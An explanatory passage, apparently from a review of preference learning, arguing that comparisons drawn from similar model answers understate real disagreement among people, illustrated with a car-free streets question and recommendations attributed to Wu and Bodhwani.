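Even a large sample of real people can't reveal a disagreement if the answers they compare all take the same side. Suppose a model offers residents two answers about car-free streets, and both recommend expansion with exemptions. Residents who want to keep car access have to pick one, and will probably choose the shorter or more polite answer, so the data record a preference about style. A reward model trained on these choices would learn nothing about the residents' opposition.

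Wu and Bodhwani cite Community Alignment as evidence that the range of candidate answers matters when a model learns from people who disagree. Developers often collect comparisons of answers from models that have already had alignment training, and the narrowing described earlier makes those answers more likely to resemble each other. If they do, the measured conflict rate between groups will understate their disagreement, and a developer could wrongly conclude that one model suits everyone.

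No later step can fully correct this, because changing the preference weights, merging the experts differently or sampling from several reward models only redistributes influence among preferences that the data contain. Wu and Bodhwani recommend seeking views that models' usual answers leave out, and recording who proposed each view and who considered it reasonable. For the car-free streets question, that would mean asking residents to write their own answers before showing them any from a model.
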